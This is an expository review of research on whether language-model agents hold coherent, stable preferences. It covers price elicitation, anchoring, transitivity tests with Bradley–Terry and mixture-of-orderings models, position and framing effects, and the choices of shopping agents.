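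Some of the failures may reflect a budget limit rather than a mistake. Suppose a guest values the city room at $200 and the harbour room at $260 but cannot spend more than $220. The most they would pay is $200 for the city room and $220 for the harbour room. At list prices of $150 and $180, these answers make the city room the better offer by $10. Based on what the guest values, the harbour room is better by $30, and the guest would correctly say so in a direct comparison. P2 would record a $40 error and a reversal, even though the guest's preferences are consistent. One of the apartment customers mentioned staying within "a reasonable rental budget", but a budget seems unlikely to explain failures across all three domains.

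The study covers only delegated preferences and has no human baseline. Ford and colleagues suggest giving people the same questions to test whether models are less consistent than the customers they stand in for.

The study did not ask models to make forced choices. The sign of a model's answer about a pair of offers implies a preference, but the model had to produce a number. It might have picked the harbour room if asked which one to book and then answered −$10 when asked for a price change. The results are good evidence that stated prices disagree with one another, but they can't show that choices would be more consistent.

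### Selling for less than they would pay

A price can also depend on whether the agent is buying or selling. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the *endowment effect*. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in language models.

One test used cheap everyday objects, including a mug, a notebook, a pen and a travel umbrella. In one version of the prompt, the model had just been given the object and had to state the minimum price it would accept for it. In the other, it did not own the object and had to state the maximum it would pay. For Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the average selling price was $5.17 and the average buying price was $7.89. Selling prices were also lower than buying prices for the other models tested, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families.

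A trader could use these prices as a money pump, gaining $2.72 each time. For such cheap objects, standard theory predicts almost no gap in either direction, because a few dollars hardly change what anyone can afford.

Tak and colleagues wondered whether the model took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted. When they told it that it had bought the object and now wanted to get rid of it, the selling price fell to $3.84. When they instead described the object as a gift that somebody else had asked to buy, the price was $4.13, still lower than under the original wording. They suggest that models trained to be helpful may name a price that seems fair to the buyer instead of the lowest one they would accept. Another possibility is that the models repeat typical prices, since people selling their belongings usually get less than a shop would charge. However, the prompts did say that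 the objects were brand new.

The study also tested two ways of introducing emotions, and the prices changed a lot. When the prompt told Qwen3-4B to show disgust, its average buying price fell from $7.89 to $4.82. When the researchers instead produced disgust by altering the model's internal activity, the price rose to $10.14. The selling price was lower than the buying price in every condition they reported for this model.

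These results come mostly from small open models pricing things for themselves, so larger agents that work for a customer may behave differently. Still, they are a reason to be careful about applying human findings on WTA and WTP to models. For example, asking for buying prices reduces preference reversals in people but may not do so in models, whose WTP can exceed their WTA, the reverse of the usual human gap.

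### Numbers that pull on the answer

The offer-pair and item questions in the study by Ford and colleagues also differ in that only the offer-pair questions include list prices. These prices may therefore have influenced only the offer-pair answers, although the researchers did not test this.

*Anchoring* is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number the respondent has just seen. In a classic 1974 experiment, people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who had first seen the number 65 gave higher estimates than those who had seen 10. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, ran this test and similar ones on six small, old models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, and most of the shifts were in the same direction as in people.

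Stronger models also showed anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the answers of several GPT models after high and low hints, and the answers were lower after the high hint in only 11 of 162 comparisons. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that the effect was milder in larger models and mildest in reasoning models, but did not disappear.

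The effect was very small in some of the newer models that Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested. The study used 50 factual questions with numerical answers. Before each estimate, the model saw a number that supposedly came from a random number generator and had to consider whether the true answer was higher or lower. The high anchor was 1.5 times the correct answer and the low anchor was the correct answer divided by 1.5. Jhang measured the effect with an index:

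anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor).

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors, which differed by a factor of 2.25. Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, so its estimates after the high anchor were typically more than twice those after the low one. GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.04, so its estimates typically differed by only about 3%. The averages for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small.

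Asking for more numbers did not reliably help. Jhang also had the models give five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. Qwen's index fell to 0.34, but GPT-OSS's rose to 0.20.

The study did not ask about prices, so its low scores may be weaker evidence about them than they seem. A random number should not influence a model that has learned the height of a mountain, and GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many questions correctly in a trial run that Jhang dropped its planned anchoring tests. There is no such fact to learn about the most a guest would pay for a harbour view, and a model that has to make up a figure could be much easier to influence.

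Results on anchoring also depend heavily on how the researcher sets up the test. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran one basic anchoring experiment in 2,430 ways, using nine models, five questions and different system prompts, anchor distances, anchor presentations and outlier rules. The anchoring index ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have picked out results showing human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring. This is a good reason to give more weight to studies like the one by Jhang, who published the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main data collection.

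### Opening prices in negotiations

Anchors in a negotiation are harder to ignore because they come from the other side. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models haggle over 161 items from Craigslist, an online marketplace. Each side had a target price, and in one condition the researchers told the seller to open above its target. They ran 322 negotiations per condition. All four models they tested, when playing both buyer and seller, agreed on significantly higher prices in that condition.

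The instruction raised the agreed price by about 26% of the gap between the two targets for GPT-4o, 29% for Qwen2.5, 38% for GPT-4 and 44% for Llama 3. These percentages are converted from effects reported on a utility scale. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. With the instruction, the seller's opening price rose from $2,550 to $2,750 and the agreed price rose from $2,150 to $2,450.

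Warning the buyer about the tactic reduced the effect, but the price still rose by 15% to 31% of the gap. Reasoning models did better as buyers, especially with a warning. When warned, QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, paid no more on average than it had without the tactic. OpenAI's o1 resisted better than GPT-4o only when warned. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may well be harder to influence.

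It is also unclear how much of this is anchoring in the strict sense. The instruction may have made the seller bargain harder throughout, and a buyer can accept a higher price without thinking the apartment is worth more. The buyer had a target but no assigned reservation price, so there was no fixed limit to check its offers against.

The buyers' satisfaction ratings did not reveal the problem. Takenami and colleagues gave both sides a satisfaction questionnaire and examined 50 cases in which GPT-4o played both roles. In 32 of them, the buyer reported more satisfaction when the seller had used the tactic, even though the agreed price was higher. The researchers think talking the seller down from a high opening price may have seemed like a success.

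*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini, acting as buyers, sometimes followed an offer with a lower one. Human buyers normally raise their offers towards the seller's price. A seller who sees an offer fall can't tell whether the buyer's limit has changed or the earlier offer meant nothing.

An irrelevant number can influence a model's answer even when the model picks from a list of options instead of stating a figure. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, turned 100 numerical questions into multiple-choice questions with nine possible answers, and put a sentence about a slot machine showing an irrelevant number before each one. They compared the results with prompts in which a row of X's replaced the number. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average answer moved towards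 a low anchor by 14% of the range of options and towards a high one by 20%. In two Llama models, the shifts were between 2% and 6%. The study tested small models on questions of fact. Reusens and colleagues found that WTP estimates inferred from choices also varied widely when they paraphrased the prompt.

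## Tests of whether a model's pairwise choices form one ordering

An agent's choices, like the prices it states, can contradict one another, for example when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To find out how often this happens, researchers ask a model to choose between many pairs of options and check whether a single set of scores can account for its answers.

### Turning choices into scores

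The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Write a list of outcomes, each a short sentence such as "You receive a kayak."
2. Pair them. A list of 500 outcomes makes 124,750 pairs, so researchers usually ask about only some of them.
3. Present each pair as a forced choice between A and B, and then again with the two outcomes swapped, because models often favour one position.
4. Repeat both versions several times in separate calls.
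5. Count how often each outcome wins.
6. Fit a statistical model that gives each outcome a score, using the scores that best reproduce the win rates.

Most studies use one of two statistical models for the last step. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, each outcome i has a score θᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

This is the same formula that governs a language model's choice between two tokens at temperature 1. In the *Thurstone model*, the value of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Whichever outcome has the higher value on that occasion wins, so

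P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the harbour, city and courtyard rooms cost the same. The agent picks the harbour room over the city room in 75% of calls, and the city room over the courtyard room in 75%, so the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. In the Bradley–Terry model these odds multiply, so the agent should pick the harbour room over the courtyard room at odds of 9 to 1, or in 90% of calls. If it does, scores of 2.2, 1.1 and 0 for the three rooms reproduce all three win rates.

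Suppose the harbour room beats the city room, the city room beats the courtyard room, and the courtyard room beats the harbour room, each in two-thirds of calls. Each room wins one comparison and loses the other by the same margin, so the best-fitting scores are all equal. The fitted model then predicts 50% for every pair and is wrong by 17 percentage points each time. Repeating the comparisons would strengthen the evidence for the cycle but would not reduce this error.

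In the example without a cycle, the harbour room's score is twice as far above the courtyard room's as it is above the city room's. This spacing depends on how often the agent changes its answer and on the noise the statistical model assumes, so it does not measure differences in monetary value. If the agent chose the harbour room in every call, the data would put no upper limit on the gap, whether the view was worth HK$50 or HK$5,000. Halving the temperature doubles the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores without changing what the agent prefers. A win rate of 99.9% implies a gap 6.3 times as large as a win rate of 75% does in the Bradley–Terry model, but only 4.6 times as large in a Thurstone model with equal σ.

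Lotteries can partly test the spacing between an agent's scores. If the scores measure how much the agent values things, an even chance of two outcomes should score halfway between them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models came closer to this.

### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues applied the procedure to 18 open and 5 proprietary models, none more recent than 2024. Their 500 outcomes ranged from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and they asked most questions ten times. They began with randomly chosen pairs and fitted a Thurstone model to score the outcomes. They then asked further rounds of questions about pairs whose outcomes had similar scores and had appeared in few questions, refitting the Thurstone model after each round.

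To test completeness, the researchers calculated how decisively each model chose on average. A model that always answered A, even when the options were swapped, counted as indifferent. To test transitivity, they drew groups of three outcomes at random and estimated the probability that the model's preferences formed a cycle. To test fit, they held back some pairs and checked whether the fitted scores predicted which outcome the model chose.

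All three measures improved with scale. Models that did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were more decisive and had fewer cycles, and the fitted scores predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% if every choice were made by coin flip.

The improvements in decisiveness and transitivity are partly linked. In the example where one scale fits perfectly, deciding each pair with a single call would still produce a cycle 11% of the time, because the less preferred room sometimes wins. If neighbouring rooms won 95% of the time instead of 75%, the cycle rate would be 0.5%. A model can therefore produce fewer cycles just by choosing more decisively, without any change in how well one ordering describes its choices.

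Newer models give similar results. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome: government policies, lives saved among people of different religions, lives saved among people of different nationalities, and lives saved among different animal species. The fitted scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome. The choices also passed checks for transitivity.

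Most tests of transitivity assume that a model's choices are transitive and look for evidence against it, so a model can pass just because the researchers asked too few questions. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) proposes a test that assumes the choices are not transitive, so passing it is evidence that they are.

### One noisy ordering or several

Scores that predict most choices can still miss a pattern in the rest. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes research that found that models' pairwise judgements are frequently intransitive. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that how often one outcome is chosen over another depends only on the gap between their scores, as does the Thurstone model when σ is the same for every outcome. Singh and Davidov write in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) that researchers rarely check this assumption,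 although violations are common.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether each of seven open models made pairwise choices that form one ordering. Each model compared every pair within four lists of 50 items: jokes (which was funnier), American cities (which was larger), radioactive isotopes (which had the longer half-life) and people whom a driverless car might hit (which one the car should sacrifice).

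Chawla and colleagues' test uses *strong stochastic transitivity*, one of several conditions that *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines. If a model picks the harbour room over the city room in 75% of calls, and the city room over the courtyard room in 70%, the condition requires it to pick the harbour room over the courtyard room in at least 75%. The weak version requires only 50%. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models' choice rates fell short of the strong condition, and compared this with the shortfall in 1,000 sets of answers simulated from one ordering with random noise.

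The real answers fell further short in nearly every case, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. The extra shortfall was almost zero when Qwen 3.6 35B compared cities, but averaged about 9 percentage points when OLMo 3 7B chose whom to sacrifice. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

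Failing the test does not rule out a single ordering, because the test assumes equal noise for all items. Mazeika and colleagues allowed each outcome its own σ. Suppose the harbour and city rooms have means of 2 and 1 and a σ of 0.3, while the courtyard room has a mean of 0 and a σ of 4, perhaps because the agent sometimes thinks of it as quiet and sometimes as dark. The harbour room then beats the city room in 99% of calls, and the city room beats the courtyard room in 60%. But the harbour room beats the courtyard room in only 69%, far below the 99% that strong stochastic transitivity requires, even though the means put the three rooms in a single order.

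Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a model draws on several orderings, each consistent in itself. This can produce cycles, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for voting in the 18th century. Suppose an agent uses each of these orderings in a third of its calls:

- harbour, city, courtyard
- city, courtyard, harbour
- courtyard, harbour, city

The harbour room beats the city room in two of the three orderings, the city room beats the courtyard room in two, and the courtyard room beats the harbour room in two. Together, the three orderings reproduce the cycle with win rates of two-thirds, and a single scale could not fit that cycle.

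In their statistical model, an answer arises in two steps. The language model first draws ordering k with probability πₖ. It then guesses at random with probability αₖ, or otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores for that ordering. Adding up the possibilities gives

P(i beats j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)))].

The fitting algorithm allows up to five orderings but starts from an assumption that favours a small number. It then generates 16,000 sets of scores, weights and guessing rates that are plausible given the answers. The variation across these sets shows how uncertain each estimate is.

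The effective number of orderings summarises the weights, and is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight. People's answers to the driverless-car question came from orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which give an effective number of 2.6. For the language models, the effective number ranged from 1 to 4.9. In 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task, one ordering had nearly all the weight.

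Adding more orderings can always fit the same data more closely, so Chawla and colleagues also tested how well the mixture predicted data left out of the fitting. They divided the pairs into five groups, held back one group at a time and fitted the scores to the rest. In most combinations, the mixture predicted the held-back win rates at least as well as a single ordering, with or without random guessing. The gains were largest for isotopes and driverless cars, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

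If an agent's choices come from a mixture of orderings, an average ranking can misdescribe what it does. Suppose an agent ranks the rooms harbour, city, courtyard in 60% of calls and in reverse order in 40%. The harbour room wins 60% of its comparisons, so a single scale shows a mild preference for it. But the agent ranks that room either first or last in every call, and a guest whose agent makes one booking gets whichever ranking that call produces.

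Several orderings don't necessarily mean several sets of values, however. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. This was confusion about a fact, and a model that knows little about hotels could be similarly confused about rooms. The number of orderings is also uncertain. In simulations, the algorithm became less reliable with five orderings, and DeepSeek's figure for driverless cars was 4.9. Gemma 4 31B's driverless-car choices don't fit the theory well, because they failed the test for a single noisy ordering but the algorithm found only one ordering in them.

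Stronger evidence against the mixture comes from Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They showed five models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, pairs of short stories about people violating different moral principles, and asked which violation was worse. The study used seven principles, which make 21 pairs. Each model judged 12 sets of these pairs, covering six levels of severity in two presentation orders. The researchers read the choice probabilities from the model's scores for the first token of its answer, so they did not need repeated calls.

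In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted one ranking. Coin flips would do this in about one set in 400, so the models' choices were far from random. But the probability of choosing the higher-ranked option was at least 90% for every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2.

Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of orderings. A mixture can fail to fit even when the majority choices form one ranking. Suppose the model chooses the harbour room over the city room in 90% of calls, and the city room over the courtyard room in 90%. At most 10% of the orderings in a mixture can reverse each preference, so at least 80% must rank the harbour room above the courtyard room. If the model chooses the harbour room over the courtyard room in only 60% of calls, no mixture fits. The statistical model that Chawla and colleagues use is such a mixture, so it could not have produced the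 other 47 sets.

Position effects may explain some of these failures, since each set used only one presentation order. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. The four rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for three of the models, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Wasson and colleagues call the apparent agreement an artefact of averaging. This may be too harsh, because averaging over presentation orders also removes a real bias, but they averaged over different stories as well. An agent judging a single case may not follow the ranking fitted to its average choices.

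### Improving one of the options

Another way to test coherence is to improve an option, because we then know how the new version should rank. Suppose an agent chooses the harbour room (A) over the city room (B), and prefers the harbour room with free breakfast (A+) to A. It should also choose A+ over B. If it chooses B, its preferences form a cycle: A+ over A, A over B, B over A+.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned this idea into a larger test at the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory Lab (MINT). They took statements from the list by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. One ladder, based on a statement about a person being happy for ten minutes, ran from a faint flicker of contentment to happiness more intense than the person had ever felt. After checks by people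 and GPT-5.5, 100 ladders remained.

The researchers compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, using 20 forced choices per comparison, 10 in each order. As the ladder option improves, its win rate against a given statement should never fall. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produced 3,000 series of seven win rates. The table shows the percentage of series in which the win rate never fell.

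| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | – |

The average was 59.5%. The models could nearly always identify the better version, choosing the higher step in 97.3% of direct comparisons within a ladder. MINT's web summary, *Incoherent Values?*, gives an example in which GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator from death. The win rate for happiness fell when the happiness increased from mild to ordinary, and again when it increased from the person's previous best to more than they had ever felt.

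This test is harder to pass than a search for cycles among unrelated outcomes. An asteroid strike and a free kayak differ so much in value that even a model with very rough judgement can rank them correctly, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in value. Fitting a scale to the answers can also assign an unrelated outcome whatever score suits them, but the order of the steps on a ladder is fixed beforehand.

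The scoring is also strict. A series fails if the win rate drops from 98% to 95%, even though the ladder option still wins easily and the majority choices contain no cycle. The failure rate of about 40% therefore doesn't measure how often the choices form cycles. Each series also has six steps at which the win rate could fall. If falls were independent, a fall at about 8% of steps would be enough to bring the pass rate down to 59.5%.

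The test is lenient in another way, because a series passes if the win rate never changes. Claude Opus 4.6's win rates were notably flat, which probably helped it get the highest score in the table. A flat series is reasonable if the other statement is far better or far worse than every step, but it is harder to explain if the win rate stays at 50%. An agent that is exactly indifferent between the harbour and city rooms should prefer whichever one comes with free breakfast. If it doesn't, it may have no settled ranking of the two rooms, which is a failure of completeness that this test doesn't detect.

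Some falls in win rate may come from the ladders themselves. In one check, GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Only 9 of the original 146 ladders passed clearly, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept inconclusive ladders that passed the other checks. Chance can also produce falls when a model's answers vary between calls. If the true win rate rises from 50% to 55% between two steps, samples of 20 independent answers at each step will show a fall about a third of the time. The result for GLM-4.5 Base is especially hard to compare with the others because the researchers calculated its win rates from token probabilities. These win rates almost never tie, so even a tiny fall counted as a failure.

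Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply grow with scale, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had suggested. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, especially the smallest, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with it. However, the two studies measure different things, so a larger model could have fewer cycles among very different outcomes and still be no better at keeping small improvements in order.

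### Transitivity, prediction and stability

The evidence bears on three separate claims: that a model's choices are mostly transitive, that a single scale predicts them well, and that this scale reflects something stable in the model.

The claim that choices are transitive holds for capable models choosing between very different outcomes. It is less certain when the options are close in value or involve moral trade-offs, as the ladders and the moral stories show. An agent's choice between similar hotel rooms is probably closer to these harder cases.

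The claim about prediction has the best support, because the fitted scores correctly predicted the winning option in more than 90% of held-out choices. However, a scale can predict the winners and still get the win rates wrong.

The evidence on stability is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple predictors on models' internal activity while the models processed a single outcome. In larger models, these predictors forecast choices almost as well as the fitted scores did. This suggests that the models represent something like a score for each outcome, though that score could be a general sense of how good people would find the outcome. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest fitted score more than 60% of the time.

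Scores may also give some indication of how models behave in longer conversations. In *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, Tim fitted Bradley–Terry scores to models' choices between values and compared them with results from Petri, a tool in which one model tests another in simulated conversations. The two agreed well for most models, though the set of comparisons was small. Rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's preferred values generally did not change whether it refused them.

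Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it had ranked highly. They asked the same seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version and near the bottom in the other. Other models then compared the two entries without being told which was which.

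The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because urging them to do their best produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. They also responded to some consequences, since entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

The result shows that a scale can predict a model's forced choices very accurately and still fail to predict how well the model works for the outcomes it ranks highest. It doesn't show that the preferences are unreal, because a model might prefer one outcome to another and still not write a better essay for it, especially if it doubts that the sponsor exists. The evidence does not yet establish that the scale reflects a stable set of preferences that guides the model's behaviour outside the test.

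## How wording, position and the available options change choices

A stable preference for the harbour room should survive changes that leave both rooms as they are, such as listing the city room first or rewording the question. The prices that models state often fail this kind of test, because irrelevant numbers can change them. Forced choices don't require a number, but they also shift with details that should not matter. In some models, an option's position affects the choice more than any of its other features.

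### The order of the options

Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between two identical investments, one labelled A and the other B. A model with no position bias would pick each about half the time. On an index where 1 means equal treatment, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.84 and Gemma 2 scored 0.80, but nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, scored below 0.1. They see no economic cost in this, since the buyer gets the same investment either way.

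Choosing by position can lead an agent to a worse option when the options are similar but not identical. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models shop for one of two products. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it viewed that product first. Most of the other models favoured the product they viewed second, but mainly when the two were otherwise similar. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the order made a difference of 2 percentage points with ordinary pairs and 47 points when the products had the same rating and price.

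The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results, which can hide a real preference. Suppose the harbour room's score is v points higher than the city room's, and whichever room comes first gets a bonus of b points. At temperature 1,

P(harbour, listed first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v + b)))

P(harbour, listed second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v − b))).

If v, the agent's preference for the harbour room, is 1 and there is no bonus for the room listed first, the agent picks the harbour room in 73% of calls. With a bonus of 3, it picks that room in 98% of calls when it comes first and 12% when it comes second, for an average of 55%. With a bonus of 6, the average is 50.3%. The agent likes the harbour room equally well in all three cases, but in the last one it looks indifferent, because an agent with no preference that always picks the first room would average 50%.

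Comparing the agent's choices in the two orders shows whether it has a position habit. An indifferent agent without one picks the harbour room half the time in each order, while an indifferent agent with a strong one picks it nearly always in one order and almost never in the other. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders, instead of the percentages, recovers the preference v, because the position bonus b is added in one order and subtracted in the other. Buchanan and Foster make a correction of this kind for models whose internal scores they can read. The correction assumes that the bonus is the same size in both orders, and it is hard to apply to a few sampled answers, since the log-odds are infinite if the agent picks the same room every time.

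### Letting models decline to choose

Developers train many models to say they have no personal preferences, so an open question may get only a disclaimer. A forced choice gets an answer, but that answer will look like a preference even if the model has none.

Mahajan and colleagues tested how allowing neutral answers ("equal" or "it depends") affects the match between the values that models endorse and the choices they make in concrete situations. They ranked 16 values for each model twice, once from abstract comparisons between the values and once from the model's choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas, which were developed from questions such as whether to lie to save a sick child. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They left neutral answers out of the rankings.

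| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Much closer; Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions probably helped by removing arbitrary picks. More capable models also had closer matches with this setup, though only 16 models had the capability scores needed for the comparison.

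The sharp drop in correlation in the last row is harder to interpret because some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma. A model that decides only 5% of them leaves 150 decisions from which to rank 16 values, and those dilemmas may be unusual. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence that the models act against their values.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own abstract ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the two rankings closer together, and it moved them further apart in the Claude models.

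An agent booking a room has to pick one, so a forced choice may still be a good guide to which room it will book. But a forced choice can't show whether the agent, or its guest, would mind having the other room.

### Different descriptions of the same decision

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models about general principles and then forced them to choose in related situations. On average, the share of answers that followed a given principle differed by 37 percentage points between the general and specific questions for GPT-4.1, and by 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

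Some of these gaps are not contradictions. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, while in a later version a driverless car hits two people to save five. Someone can accept the first trade and reject the second. Another question was whether people in general value looks over money in a partner, but the model then had to choose a partner for itself while playing a character called Peter.

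*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested how wording affects whether models choose the premium version of a product. The average model was more than twice as likely to do so when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure rather than practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the premium share by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account raised it by 36%. The response to buying for pleasure may be good judgement, since the buyer's purpose is useful information. The gift card result is better evidence of a framing effect, because only the source of the money changes.

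*What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), found larger shifts when the researchers changed the whole story around a decision. They gave mostly small open models the *dictator game*, in which player A offers player B a share of a pot of money. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so A has no selfish reason to offer anything. Most of the models still offered close to half.

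The offers depended on the model's role. As an adviser to player A, Mistral Small 3.1 suggested offering about 1%. When told to play A itself in the same game, it offered about 44%. Llama 4 Scout showed almost the same change.

The researchers then rewrote the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount on currency, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The trader's possible payoffs match player A's, but the models' offers moved towards zero. In the original game, changing the size of the pot made almost no difference.

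The models' preferences may still be coherent, since someone might split a windfall with another player yet refuse to give a large financial institution a discount. The models also recognised the original game and mentioned research on it when they explained their offers, so their even splits may partly reflect research on how people play. Rewriting the game seems to have changed their offers partly by making that research less relevant.

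The offers were also numbers, so they are not direct evidence about forced choices. Cook and colleagues' job-search experiment comes closer, because models had to accept or reject wage offers. The aim was to earn as much as possible over a lifetime, and accepting meant keeping the wage permanently and losing unemployment benefit. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage lower than the benefit, which is a mistake given that aim. How often they did so depended partly on the story in the prompt.

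### Adding an option

Adding a decoy can change which of two options people choose, and extra options affect models' choices too. These effects violate *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is added.

Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was clearly worse than one already on the menu. On an index where 1 means that the odds between the original two did not move, the models scored between 0.12 (Gemma 4) and 0.92 (Llama 3.1 8B). The same models scored at least 0.86 for transitivity. A model can do well on transitivity and badly on this index because a change in the odds often leaves the favourite unchanged. If the odds for the harbour room fall from 9:1 to 3:1, it is still the agent's usual choice. An extra room is likely to change the usual choice only when the odds start close to even. The odds tended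 to move more in models with strong position habits, so the two problems may have a common cause.

However, this condition is not always reasonable. Suppose an agent picks the harbour room in 60% of calls and the city room in 40%, and the hotel lists the city room again under another name. If the odds between the original two listings stay fixed, the shares become 43%, 28.5% and 28.5%, so the harbour room loses bookings to a duplicate. An agent that recognises the duplicate should keep choosing the harbour room 60% of the time and split the other 40% between the two city room listings.

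*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports this test on Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. Jev sorted text, such as messages from bank customers, into categories. When a paraphrase of the strongest wrong answer was added, the correct answer's probability fell only from 66% to 64%. Fixed odds would have cut it to about 49%. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the two wrong answers' combined probability, so Jev did not treat them as fully equivalent.

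Even an unrelated option with almost no chance of winning typically changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 1.2. With 255 options, the factor was between 2 and 3. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated these shifts, but, as with the model judges, giving up side-by-side comparison also had a drawback: the model picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. These tasks have correct answers, so the figures may not apply to preferences between hotel rooms.

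### What shopping agents respond to

Cherep and colleagues tested choices in a more realistic setting, an online shop. The agent had two product pages open and had to put one product in its basket. Before the agent saw the pages, the researchers' software changed them, for instance by adjusting a price or adding the line "This product is a best seller!" The researchers used 50 pairs of products with similar ratings and prices, and ran more than 80,000 trials. They also had 30 people make 50 choices each.

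The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance of choosing a product. The last column covers pairs of products with equal ratings and prices. The human participants did not see these pairs.

| | Viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Persuasive line | Persuasive line, equal products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
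| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
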